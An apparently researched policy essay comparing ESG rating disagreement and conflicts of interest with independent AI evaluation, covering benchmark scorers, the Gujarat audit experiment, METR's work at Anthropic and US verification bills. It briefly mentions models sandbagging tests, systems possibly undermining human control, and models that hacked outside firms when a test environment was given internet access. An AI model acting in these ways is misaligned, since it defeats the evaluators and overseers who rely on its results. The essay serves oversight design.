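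Some raters also license indexes, the lists of shares that investment funds follow. A study by Agrawal, Liu and colleagues found signs that this business influences ratings too, according to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, *ESG Ratings of ESG Index Providers*. These findings matter for AI because they come from an industry where the users of ratings pay for them. Making AI developers' customers pay for evaluations would remove one conflict of interest, but an evaluator could still favour companies that buy something else from its parent company.

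### Disagreement and bias are different things

Some of these commercial ties cannot explain the disagreement that Berg and colleagues measured among ESG raters, because the ratings they used date from 2014, five years before the two takeovers.

The effect is also too small to explain why ratings disagree. Suppose two raters agreed perfectly, and one of them then raised a random half of its companies by 0.17 standard deviations. Their correlation would still be above 0.99. A rater could therefore favour its clients by as much as Li and colleagues found, and its correlation with other raters would barely change. Finding this bias requires comparing the ratings of clients and non-clients.

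Ratings can agree closely and still be wrong. *Tilting the wrong firms?* (Bams and van der Kroft, 2022) found that high ratings from Refinitiv, MSCI and FTSE were all associated with worse sustainability performance. The raters gave credit for promises that companies had still not kept as much as 15 years later. An investor comparing the three ratings would not have noticed the problem, because all three erred in the same direction.

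AI evaluators could share errors even more easily, because many of them use the same few language models as judges. Three of the five safety benchmarks in a recent study by two MIT researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to decide whether an answer was harmful. If that model tends to miss some kind of harm, such as bad advice given in a friendly tone, all three benchmarks could miss it.

### AI ratings already disagree

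Among AI ratings, scorecards of companies are the most like ESG ratings. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, covers nine companies. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded them on 37 indicators, from current harms to governance, and Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

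*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies' written plans for managing severe risks against 65 criteria. It gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, had given Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute had also ranked Google DeepMind higher. The paper attributes the difference to scope, since it counted only commitments in the written frameworks, while the others also considered things like safety research. That seems right, although a one-point lead means little. The paper also discloses that SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, had helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework. This is a familiar conflict of interest, but it can't explain why Meta scored above Google DeepMind.

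Tests of AI models disagree as well. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* compared how four benchmarks ranked twelve models and found a Kendall's W of 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). That is no more agreement than random orderings would produce. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was by far the most vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in material it was handling, yet had one of the lowest rates of misbehaviour on a test of what models do to reach a goal. These benchmarks cover different risks, so the disagreement is mostly scope divergence. Desai and colleagues' finding that benchmarks for the *same* safety concept often rank models differently is more worrying, because different scope is a weaker explanation for that disagreement.

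The closest AI counterpart to the ESG decomposition is *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). The paper compares five benchmarks that test whether a model complies with harmful requests, all based on the usage policies of major AI companies. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, which is a judge model with instructions and a scale. Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected 13 open models' responses to every set of prompts, then had all five scorers mark the same responses. This produced 25 combinations of prompts and scorer, only five of which were the benchmarks as designed.

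The scorers reached very different verdicts on the responses to one set of prompts, from a benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | What it looks for | Responses rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | About 45% |
| HarmEval | An ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Substantial help that violates policy | About 29% |
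| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

Across the whole study, changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more (a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points) than changing the prompts (9.9 points). Changing the scorer affects only measurement, while changing the prompts affects both scope and measurement, so this looks like a stronger version of the ESG result. But the scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the finding suggestive rather than conclusive.

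Different scorers could still be useful if they ranked the models in the same order. The order held at the extremes, where Google's Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models in every combination the researchers ranked. Models in the middle moved much more, and one adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 places. A buyer is more likely to be choosing between models in the middle than between the safest model and one whose makers had deliberately removed its safeguards.

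Agreement also depended on the type of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested convergent validity by checking whether different benchmarks ranked models more similarly for the same harm than a single benchmark did for different harms. Only four of ten categories met this standard. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. People argue more about what counts as hateful than about what counts as fraud, so some of this disagreement may be about values.

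These studies compared public benchmarks and scorecards, many of them from academics or non-profits. No published study appears to have compared the ratings that several paid private evaluators gave the same AI systems. Such a study would be hard to do while most audit reports stay inside the client's organisation, because Berg and colleagues needed ESG raters to share both their ratings and the indicators behind them.

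### How far the comparison holds

AI evaluators face several of the conditions that made ESG raters disagree. Words like "safe" and "fair" are at least as contested as "responsible", and many evaluators keep their questions or scoring methods private. AI evaluators also depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. In its survey response for the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), xAI said it had commissioned outside tests but didn't name the testers. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of 30 leading AI agents had published formal safety and evaluation documents of their own. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reviewed earlier efforts to score AI companies and found that all of those efforts had faced this lack of information.

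A change in a rater's method can also look like a change in what it rates. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (2024) describes how Refinitiv revised its method and lowered scores by an average of 7.8 points out of 100, with some scores changing by as much as 25. After MSCI bought several older raters in 2010, it replaced a method that treated all industries alike with one that used different indicators for each. Companies' ratings rose or fell without the companies having done anything, according to Esade's *ESG ratings shape markets*. Gloo's faith scores similarly jumped after it cut its set of questions.

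The strongest reason to expect AI ratings to agree more than ESG ratings is that evaluators can repeat each other's tests. An AI evaluator can give a model the same prompts a rival used and compare the results, whereas an ESG rater can't rerun a company's year to check how it treated its workers. If two evaluators disagree about a chatbot's fairness, they can exchange questions and scoring rules and probably find the cause within days.

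Khan and Hadfield-Menell could trace the 97% on ForbiddenQuestions to its scorer because they had everything they needed to repeat the test. But the scorers were already judging identical responses, so a lack of common data didn't cause their disagreement. Repeating a test identifies the cause of a disagreement without settling who is right. It also works better for a downloadable model than for a hiring tool, because an auditor of a hiring tool needs the employer's private records.

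AI models also change much faster than companies do. A developer can update a chatbot within weeks of a test, so two evaluators may disagree because they tested different versions under the same name. The experts for the Future of Life Institute's index stopped taking evidence on June 3, a month before publication. ESG raters often work from annual reports and can be slow to notice a change in a company. An AI evaluator can make version differences visible by publishing the exact version and test date, and can keep its ratings current by testing again after an update.

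A less welcome difference between ESG and AI ratings is who pays for them. An ESG rater usually publishes or sells its rating whether or not the company likes it, but an AI developer that pays for its own evaluation can often keep a bad result private. If every developer published only favourable reports, the published AI ratings would agree quite well, and the disagreement would be in the unpublished reports. So agreement among published AI audits should give customers little reassurance.

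### Noise or honest pluralism

Berg and colleagues warn that averaging several ESG ratings may mislead, because the rater effect shows that the raters' errors aren't independent. Averaging would work well if disagreement were just independent noise around a true score, as some people assume. *Understanding ESG Ratings* (2026), a review of recent research, cites evidence that better company reporting tends to reduce disagreement without eliminating it, as one would expect if noise were only part of the explanation.

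Others see the disagreement as legitimate because people care about different things. An investor who won't fund weapons and one who worries mainly about climate change need different ratings. Berg and colleagues accept this argument for differences in scope and weight, but they consider measurement divergence a problem, at least for anyone who thinks ratings should depend on checkable facts.

This division works less well for AI because, when values are contested, a disagreement about measurement can be a disagreement about ethics. It would class the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS as one about measurement, since both were scoring fairness, but they disagreed about what fairness requires. The same is true when one scorer penalizes any answer about a forbidden topic and another penalizes only usable instructions.

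Researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting on whether AI answers about mental health were safe, empathetic and correct, and opinion was almost evenly split (Stanford University, 2026). Nina Vasan, one of the researchers, called the disagreement "structural, not just noise" in Stanford HAI's *Stanford study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*. If half the experts score an answer 90 and half score it 30, the average of 60 represents nobody's opinion. Her colleague Kiana Jafari warned that training a model on such averages steers it "toward no one's ideal at all".

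Repeating an evaluation can help show whether evaluators disagree because their tests are noisy or because they hold different values. An evaluator with a noisy test will give different scores when it rates the same answers again. One with a different view of safety should give much the same scores each time and be able to explain in advance where it will differ from others. A rater that always favours its parent company's clients is also consistent, so the explanation has to refer to a value that a customer might share.

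Ratings can also be more informative when they differ. In *The Market for ESG Ratings*, Azarmsa and Shapiro built an economic model of competing raters and found that investors learn most when each rater specialises in different categories. But when investors care strongly about several categories, the raters spread their effort across all of them. If the same holds for AI, a buyer would be better off with one evaluator that is very good at testing privacy and another that is very good at testing child safety than with two that do both moderately well, even if the specialists' scores hardly correlate.

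### Why the European Union did not choose one method

The European Union adopted Regulation 2024/3005 on ESG ratings in 2024, and it is due to apply from July 2026. Raters that operate in the EU will generally need authorisation from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator. They must use rigorous, systematic methods that they can justify, review those methods regularly, and disclose them along with their data sources and main assumptions. They must also state whether they measure financial risk to the company, the company's effect on the world, or both, which should help the ordinary investors whose confusion MSCI's chief executive described. A rater that combines environmental, social and governance scores into one grade must disclose the weight given to each.

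To limit conflicts of interest, the regulation stops a rater from selling consulting, credit ratings or audits through the legal entity that issues its ESG ratings. It allows some other combinations of services if the rater keeps them separate. Raters must also identify and manage their conflicts, including those that come from their owners. The European Commission's proposal for the law cited the study by Li and colleagues, according to the research brief. One corporate group can still own a credit rater and an ESG rater as separate companies. Moody's and S&P had acquired their ESG raters as subsidiaries, and the ESG ratings of their credit clients still rose, so legal separation alone may not be enough.

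The regulation lets raters choose their own methods and bars public authorities from interfering with the content of ratings. Legislators wanted investors to have a choice of approaches. A single official method would have made ratings much easier to compare, but legislators would have had to decide for every investor how much a worker's safety counts against a ton of carbon. Any mistake in that method would also have affected every rating.

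Disclosing the weights has a drawback, since companies can then concentrate on whatever counts most. Researchers writing on LexBlog, a site for legal commentary, found that when Sustainalytics increased a criterion's weight by one percentage point, companies' raw scores on it rose by about 14% in the same month. A company is unlikely to reform its supply chain in a month, so much of that increase may have come from better paperwork or changes in how Sustainalytics scored the criterion.

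Publishing weights will also do little to explain why ratings differ, because weights accounted for only 6% of the divergence. Berg and colleagues proposed that regulators make raters map their data onto a shared list of categories while keeping their own methods. Investors could then tell disagreements about scope from disagreements about measurement. For AI, a comparable rule would have to cover the prompts, the judge model and its scoring instructions, because changing only the scorer can change a safety score from 12% to 97%. An evaluator worried about gaming could give the prompts to a regulator or a rival under a confidentiality agreement and publish the rest.

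## What independence requires of an evaluator

Being a separate legal entity gives an evaluator one kind of independence, but its independence also depends on who selects it, pays it, gives it access to the system, sets the criteria, and controls publication. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects and not in others.

The table compares METR's work at Anthropic with New York's hiring audits and pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where researchers tested a reform.

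| | METR at Anthropic | New York hiring audits | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic | Employer | Factory | Random draw |
| Who pays | METR's donors | Employer | Factory | Central pool |
| Who grants access | Anthropic | Employer and vendor | Factory, as the law requires | Factory, as the law requires |
| Who sets the criteria | METR, partly using Anthropic's measures | City | Government | Government |
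| Who controls publication | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Employer | Auditor must report to the regulator | Auditor must report to the regulator |

A company that selects its evaluator can usually also decide not to have one. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, describes outside assessments as something its members arrange "where appropriate". Who writes the criteria matters as much as who selects the evaluator. In a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A company that hires an outsider to run its own test hands over the grading but still decides what the test measures.

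### A non-profit that needs permission

METR takes no fees from developers, but it needs their permission to examine an unreleased model, and the terms of access limit what it can find. The Future of Life Institute (2026) cites METR's early evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". METR could not have detected sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, without seeing the model's internal reasoning.

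METR now has much better access at Anthropic. Six of its employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared this kind of arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. He argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

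He is right about authority, because a bank can't make its supervisor leave. The social ties are harder to assess, since METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports. But that criticism doesn't show that METR could insist on seeing something the company wanted to hide.

### A paid auditor the client cannot dismiss

A company could be required to pay for an audit while somebody else picks the auditor, sets the fee and decides whether to rehire the auditor the next year. In practice, this auditor could be more independent than METR, though it would be less so by the usual test of who pays. It would not lose money or future work by writing a harsh report, and the company would have to give it access.

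An auditor like this gets the same fee for a careless audit as for a careful one, so somebody still needs to check its work. It could also threaten to write a bad report unless the client paid extra. A fixed fee stops it from openly raising the price, but not from taking a bribe. A reform that protects an auditor from its client therefore also has to protect the public and the client from careless or corrupt audits.

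### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on such a reform comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

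Under the system's rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

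The researchers worked with the regulator on a sample of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They had randomly assigned 233 of these to a reformed system for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
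3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers compared the auditor's reading for each pollutant with the repeat reading:

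error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of repeat readings

They averaged the errors for water and for air separately, then took the mean of the two. One measure of water pollution had a legal limit of 30 milligrams per litre and a standard deviation of 203. If an auditor reported 29 where the college found 232, the error for that pollutant would be −1 standard deviation, and the reported figure would put the plant just within the law.

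Auditors under the old system often reported pollution readings a little below the legal limit. For particles in chimney smoke, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the repeat readings at those plants fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just under the limit, because the plant then passes without looking suspiciously clean.

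Across all the pollutants, 56% of repeat readings at plants under the old system were within the limits, but auditors reported that 84% were. The reform cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5, so some false reporting continued even with random assignment and repeat checks.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit at a plant in the reformed system than at one in the old system. Because the same firms reported differently under different incentives, it is unlikely that the reform worked just by attracting more honest firms.

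Plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the cuts came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

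The size of this effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduced the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers had good reason to believe the extreme readings, since the same plants had records of violations and high readings for other pollutants. The effect on auditors' honesty is still better established than the size of the effect on pollution.

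### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the reformed system got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues thought the sample was too small to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, whoever paid the fee. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could accept both the higher fee and a bribe. And random assignment wouldn't help if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking readings.

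The evidence on two parts of the reform is weaker. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they thought checks might happen there too. The researchers didn't randomise either comparison, so something else could explain the changes.

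This matters for AI because people tend to focus on payment. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, for instance, proposes that the leading developers pay into a common assessment fund. Such a fund would resemble Gujarat's central pool, but the Gujarat study is evidence for a pool combined with random assignment, repeat checks and pay for accuracy. That pool's money was also raised for the study rather than collected from the plants. A developer that contributed a large share of a common fund might have some influence over how the money was spent.

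### From smoke to software

Much of what the reform needed already existed. The government had chosen the pollutants and the limits, plants had to submit an audit, and the regulator received the results. The regulator also punished plants often enough for the results to matter. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity at about one in ten of the plants that later submitted audits. New York can't penalise an employer for a low impact ratio, so more truthful hiring audits would put less pressure on employers to change their tools than more truthful pollution audits put on plants to cut pollution.

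A repeat reading also works best when everybody agrees what the instrument should measure. Auditors and engineering colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places, using the same technology and procedures. An impact ratio comes fairly close to meeting this condition. A second auditor with the employer's records could recalculate it, and would quickly catch anyone who had used a random number generator to produce the scores. But the second auditor would follow the same city rules, so the check would reproduce any flaw in the mandated formula.

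For a broad construct such as safety, it isn't clear what the repeat reading should be. The five scorers Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared rated between 12% and 97% of the same responses unsafe. If an evaluator used one of these scorers and the checker used another, Gujarat's accuracy formula would count an honest difference in definition as an error. Once pay depended on the formula, evaluators would have a reason to adopt the checker's definition whether or not it was a good one, so closer agreement between their scores wouldn't necessarily mean they were measuring safety better.

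The problem is worse for the risk that people lose control of AI. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. She worries that talk of auditing and verifying is premature, because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. A fully independent evaluator would have the same difficulty.

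Even in Gujarat, a plant knew when the auditor was coming and could run its pollution controls harder that day. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on tests, would create a similar problem for an AI evaluator. However, a developer can keep an exact copy of the tested model so that a second evaluator could repeat the test months later, whereas an auditor can't remeasure a past day's emissions.

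There are two more reasons for caution. First, 42 audit firms worked on the Gujarat plants in the first year, whereas few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, so random assignment would have few evaluators to draw from. Second, much of the false reporting in Gujarat looks like deliberate invention. Auditors who persuade themselves that a client's system is acceptable, as Moore and colleagues think accountants often do, might respond differently to the threat of a check. Random assignment should still help, because it removes much of their reason to want a favourable answer.

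The experiment supports the fairly narrow claim about AI that changing who selects and pays evaluators, and checking their work, could make their reports much more honest where evaluators can repeat a measurement and a regulator acts on the result. Duflo and colleagues warned that their results might not apply to other industries.

### The rules evaluators write for themselves

AI evaluators have begun to write professional rules without waiting for a regulator. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers evaluators' access, pay that depends on the findings, and recusal for conflicts of interest. Rules on such pay address only part of what went wrong in Gujarat, where plants could also hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

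*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper on outside audits of leading developers, also aims to cover selection. It calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for cooling-off periods when people move between auditors and AI companies. It also recommends that auditors choose their own metrics rather than only confirm results on the company's metrics.

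The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly examines a particular system. The paper describes this as the best of current practice and recommends it as a minimum for models within about a year of the most advanced. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's claims and a look at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for leading developers. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

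These levels mainly describe how much an auditor can verify for itself. A company could give deep access to an auditor it had picked for being friendly, so a buyer would need to know both the assurance level and who selected the auditor.

Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A ban on equity is easy to check and obey. Operational dependence is harder to avoid. Accenture, for example, uses Anthropic's programming tool heavily, and METR needs Anthropic's permission to see its models.

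The people who write these rules have interests too. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI. Former OpenAI staff founded it, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. AVERI's early donors included Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI systems, as well as current and former employees of leading AI companies. Brundage's many co-authors on the paper include people from Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company, METR and Apollo Research.

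Evaluators would get more work if audits became standard, and an insurer would get better information about what it insures. The proposals may still be right, and some of them, such as cooling-off periods, would restrict evaluators. But readers should be more sceptical when the paper recommends expanding the industry than when it recommends limits on auditors.

### Wide access and limited publication

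When METR assessed in November how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it had good access, but Anthropic controlled publication. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

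METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress might have looked slower than it was, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

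Readers can follow that part of the argument because METR published the numbers. METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and called this estimate substantially uncertain. But it couldn't publish some of the most relevant evidence it had seen, including estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power) and details of what was limiting research.

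Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions more harmful, because other researchers might have interpreted the same evidence differently. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a serious one for anyone who wants AI to advance more slowly, because a good account of how one company doubled its rate of progress could help its rivals do the same. But redaction also protects Anthropic's lead. Its commercial interest and the public's interest in safety both favour redaction, so an outsider can't tell which one decided a particular case.

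*Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that companies and auditors will publish redacted reports, but suggests giving the full version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. A regulator who had read the full report could at least say whether the public version was misleading. That would not address Cotra's argument that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Researchers can't criticise or improve a method if they can't see how it led to the conclusion.

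Anthropic also limited what METR examined. The original plan included a check of how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. That division is some evidence of how much a company values safety in practice, and only an insider can measure it. METR disclosed the change, so the public at least knows that nobody outside the company has checked how it divides its computing power.

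METR also disclosed its own conflicts. One team member who had discussed a job with Anthropic received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. A strict recusal rule would have taken the person off the project. Although donors paid its staff, METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

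Despite this openness, nobody outside Anthropic can currently repeat METR's evaluation to check the result, whereas the colleges in Gujarat could repeat an auditor's reading within days. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, made a related point about METR's place at Anthropic, saying that repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

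### Choosing what to measure

Gujarat's auditors measured particles, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and several kinds of water pollution because the audit rules required it. The reform made them report their readings more honestly but gave nobody a reason to measure how often workers got hurt. That was reasonable, since a court and a regulator had designed the scheme to deal with pollution. AI evaluators often have no required list of measurements, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving them more freedom to choose their metrics.

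The paper makes some of these choices itself by recommending that auditors concentrate on four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Fairness isn't on the list, though an auditor might examine discrimination as unintended behaviour. The list may be defensible, but removing every financial tie between auditors and developers wouldn't show whether it is the right one.

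Public bodies have the same problem even though they don't need fees. Britain's AI Security Institute published notes from a discussion in which evaluators left open which measures to prioritise when money, people and time are short. According to the institute's summary, France's national institute for AI evaluation has since suggested that evaluators first work out which decision a test will inform. This is good advice for avoiding useless tests, but it requires choosing whose decision matters. A government deciding whether to allow a model's release needs different evidence from a parent deciding whether a child should use it.

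Some evaluators leave the choice to experts. Forum AI, a company that recruits well-known people to judge AI systems, relies on their reputations to keep them independent. Its *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that experts with public names have too much to lose from giving in to quiet pressure, and that having dispassionate, independent thinkers matters more than having an exactly balanced panel. A reputation might well stop an expert from changing a score to please a client. But honest experts can still disagree, as the psychiatrists did about mental health advice, so whoever picks the panel strongly influences which answers score well.

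## Proposals for who should choose, pay and license evaluators

Governments could license private evaluators, require AI developers to buy insurance, assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund, run their own tests of AI systems, or protect outsiders who test without an invitation. These proposals differ in who picks the evaluator, who pays, who decides which values to measure, and which values would still go unmeasured.

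### Licensed verifiers that compete for clients

The idea that has advanced furthest in American legislatures is the *independent verification organisation* (IVO), a private body that a government licenses to check whether AI developers meet set outcomes. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea as "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, calls his version "private governance" and likens it to bank supervision. Fathom turned Ball's version into a model law.

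The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* opposes current proposals for private verifiers but sets out the reasoning behind them. Legislators understand AI systems less well than developers do, and rules fixed in advance go out of date. Private verifiers work more closely with the technology, and competition should push them to keep improving their methods.

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield also argue from recent accidents in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026). In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked three other firms earlier in the year, because a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access. Anthropic discovered the break-ins only when a similar disclosure from OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Freedman and Hadfield point out that no independent institution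 would have discovered the break-ins or made Anthropic report them. That is a good argument for an outside body with a duty to report, but a weaker argument that such a body would have noticed the break-ins, since Anthropic missed them for months despite having all its own records.

Kalkar and colleagues compared the American laws and bills on independent verification as they stood in October 2026. These are the main ones:

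| Law or bill | Status | Compulsory? | Who approves evaluators | What they assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | No | Government Operations Agency | Risks of an AI system or model |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026, as a pilot | No | Department of Consumer Protection | Risks and harms the state specifies |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Not specified | Catastrophic risks |
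| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | No | Attorney general | Whatever risks the evaluator chooses |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026, since revised | Yes, for the largest developers | Department of Commerce | Catastrophic risks |

An earlier version of California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. The law Governor Newsom signed is much milder. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, and no company has to hire an IVO. The law takes effect on January 1, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, but the state agency has until 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs.

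SB 813 lets an independent verification organization (IVO) take payment from the company it assesses, at "reasonable market rates", as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Plants in Gujarat also paid market rates for their pollution audits, and those rates were too low to cover the cost of proper readings. The rule also leaves evaluators with an incentive to please companies that might hire them again.

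A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing the audits it covers. Both laws define these audits as checks on the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so the definition excludes checks for values that no state law mentions. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws, at little cost in the case of SB 813, which doesn't require it to buy anything.

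Connecticut may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court without protecting it completely. Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an evaluation. Its auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but the law doesn't specify who approves them. If nobody assigns the auditors, developers will presumably hire their own, and "financially independent" may then be as weak a requirement as it is in New York, where an auditor's fee doesn't count as a financial stake.

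The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act would have applied to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years. Each would have had to retain a licensed IVO "of its choice", in the Foundation for American Innovation's words. The Institute for Law & AI expects that developers would typically choose and pay their IVOs, both under this bill and in Connecticut.

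*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, contains safeguards that New York's hiring law lacks. The IVO would see unredacted records. At least every six months, it would send a report to the developer and the regulator at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold a bad one from the regulator. The regulator would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless the IVO had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

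Losing a licence is a serious penalty, but catastrophes are rare. If a lenient IVO had a 2% chance each year of approving a model that visibly fails, it would keep its licence for 50 years on average, and its leniency would attract clients the whole time. To catch it before then, the regulator would have to inspect its work, which requires the expertise that licensing was supposed to let the government do without.

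Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared it in early December with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, and judged it the least prescriptive of the three. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce with power to block dangerous models. None had become law. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, which apparently lets the developers choose their own auditors.

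Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* assigns building, testing and standard-setting to separate entities. The government sets the outcomes, and independent verification organisations (IVOs) check whether developers meet them. The bills separate these roles less clearly. Under the July text, an organisation applying for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and metrics, and the regulator would decide whether they were adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The applicant would therefore have much influence over what "acceptable" means. Ohio's bill goes further and lets the IVO choose the risks.

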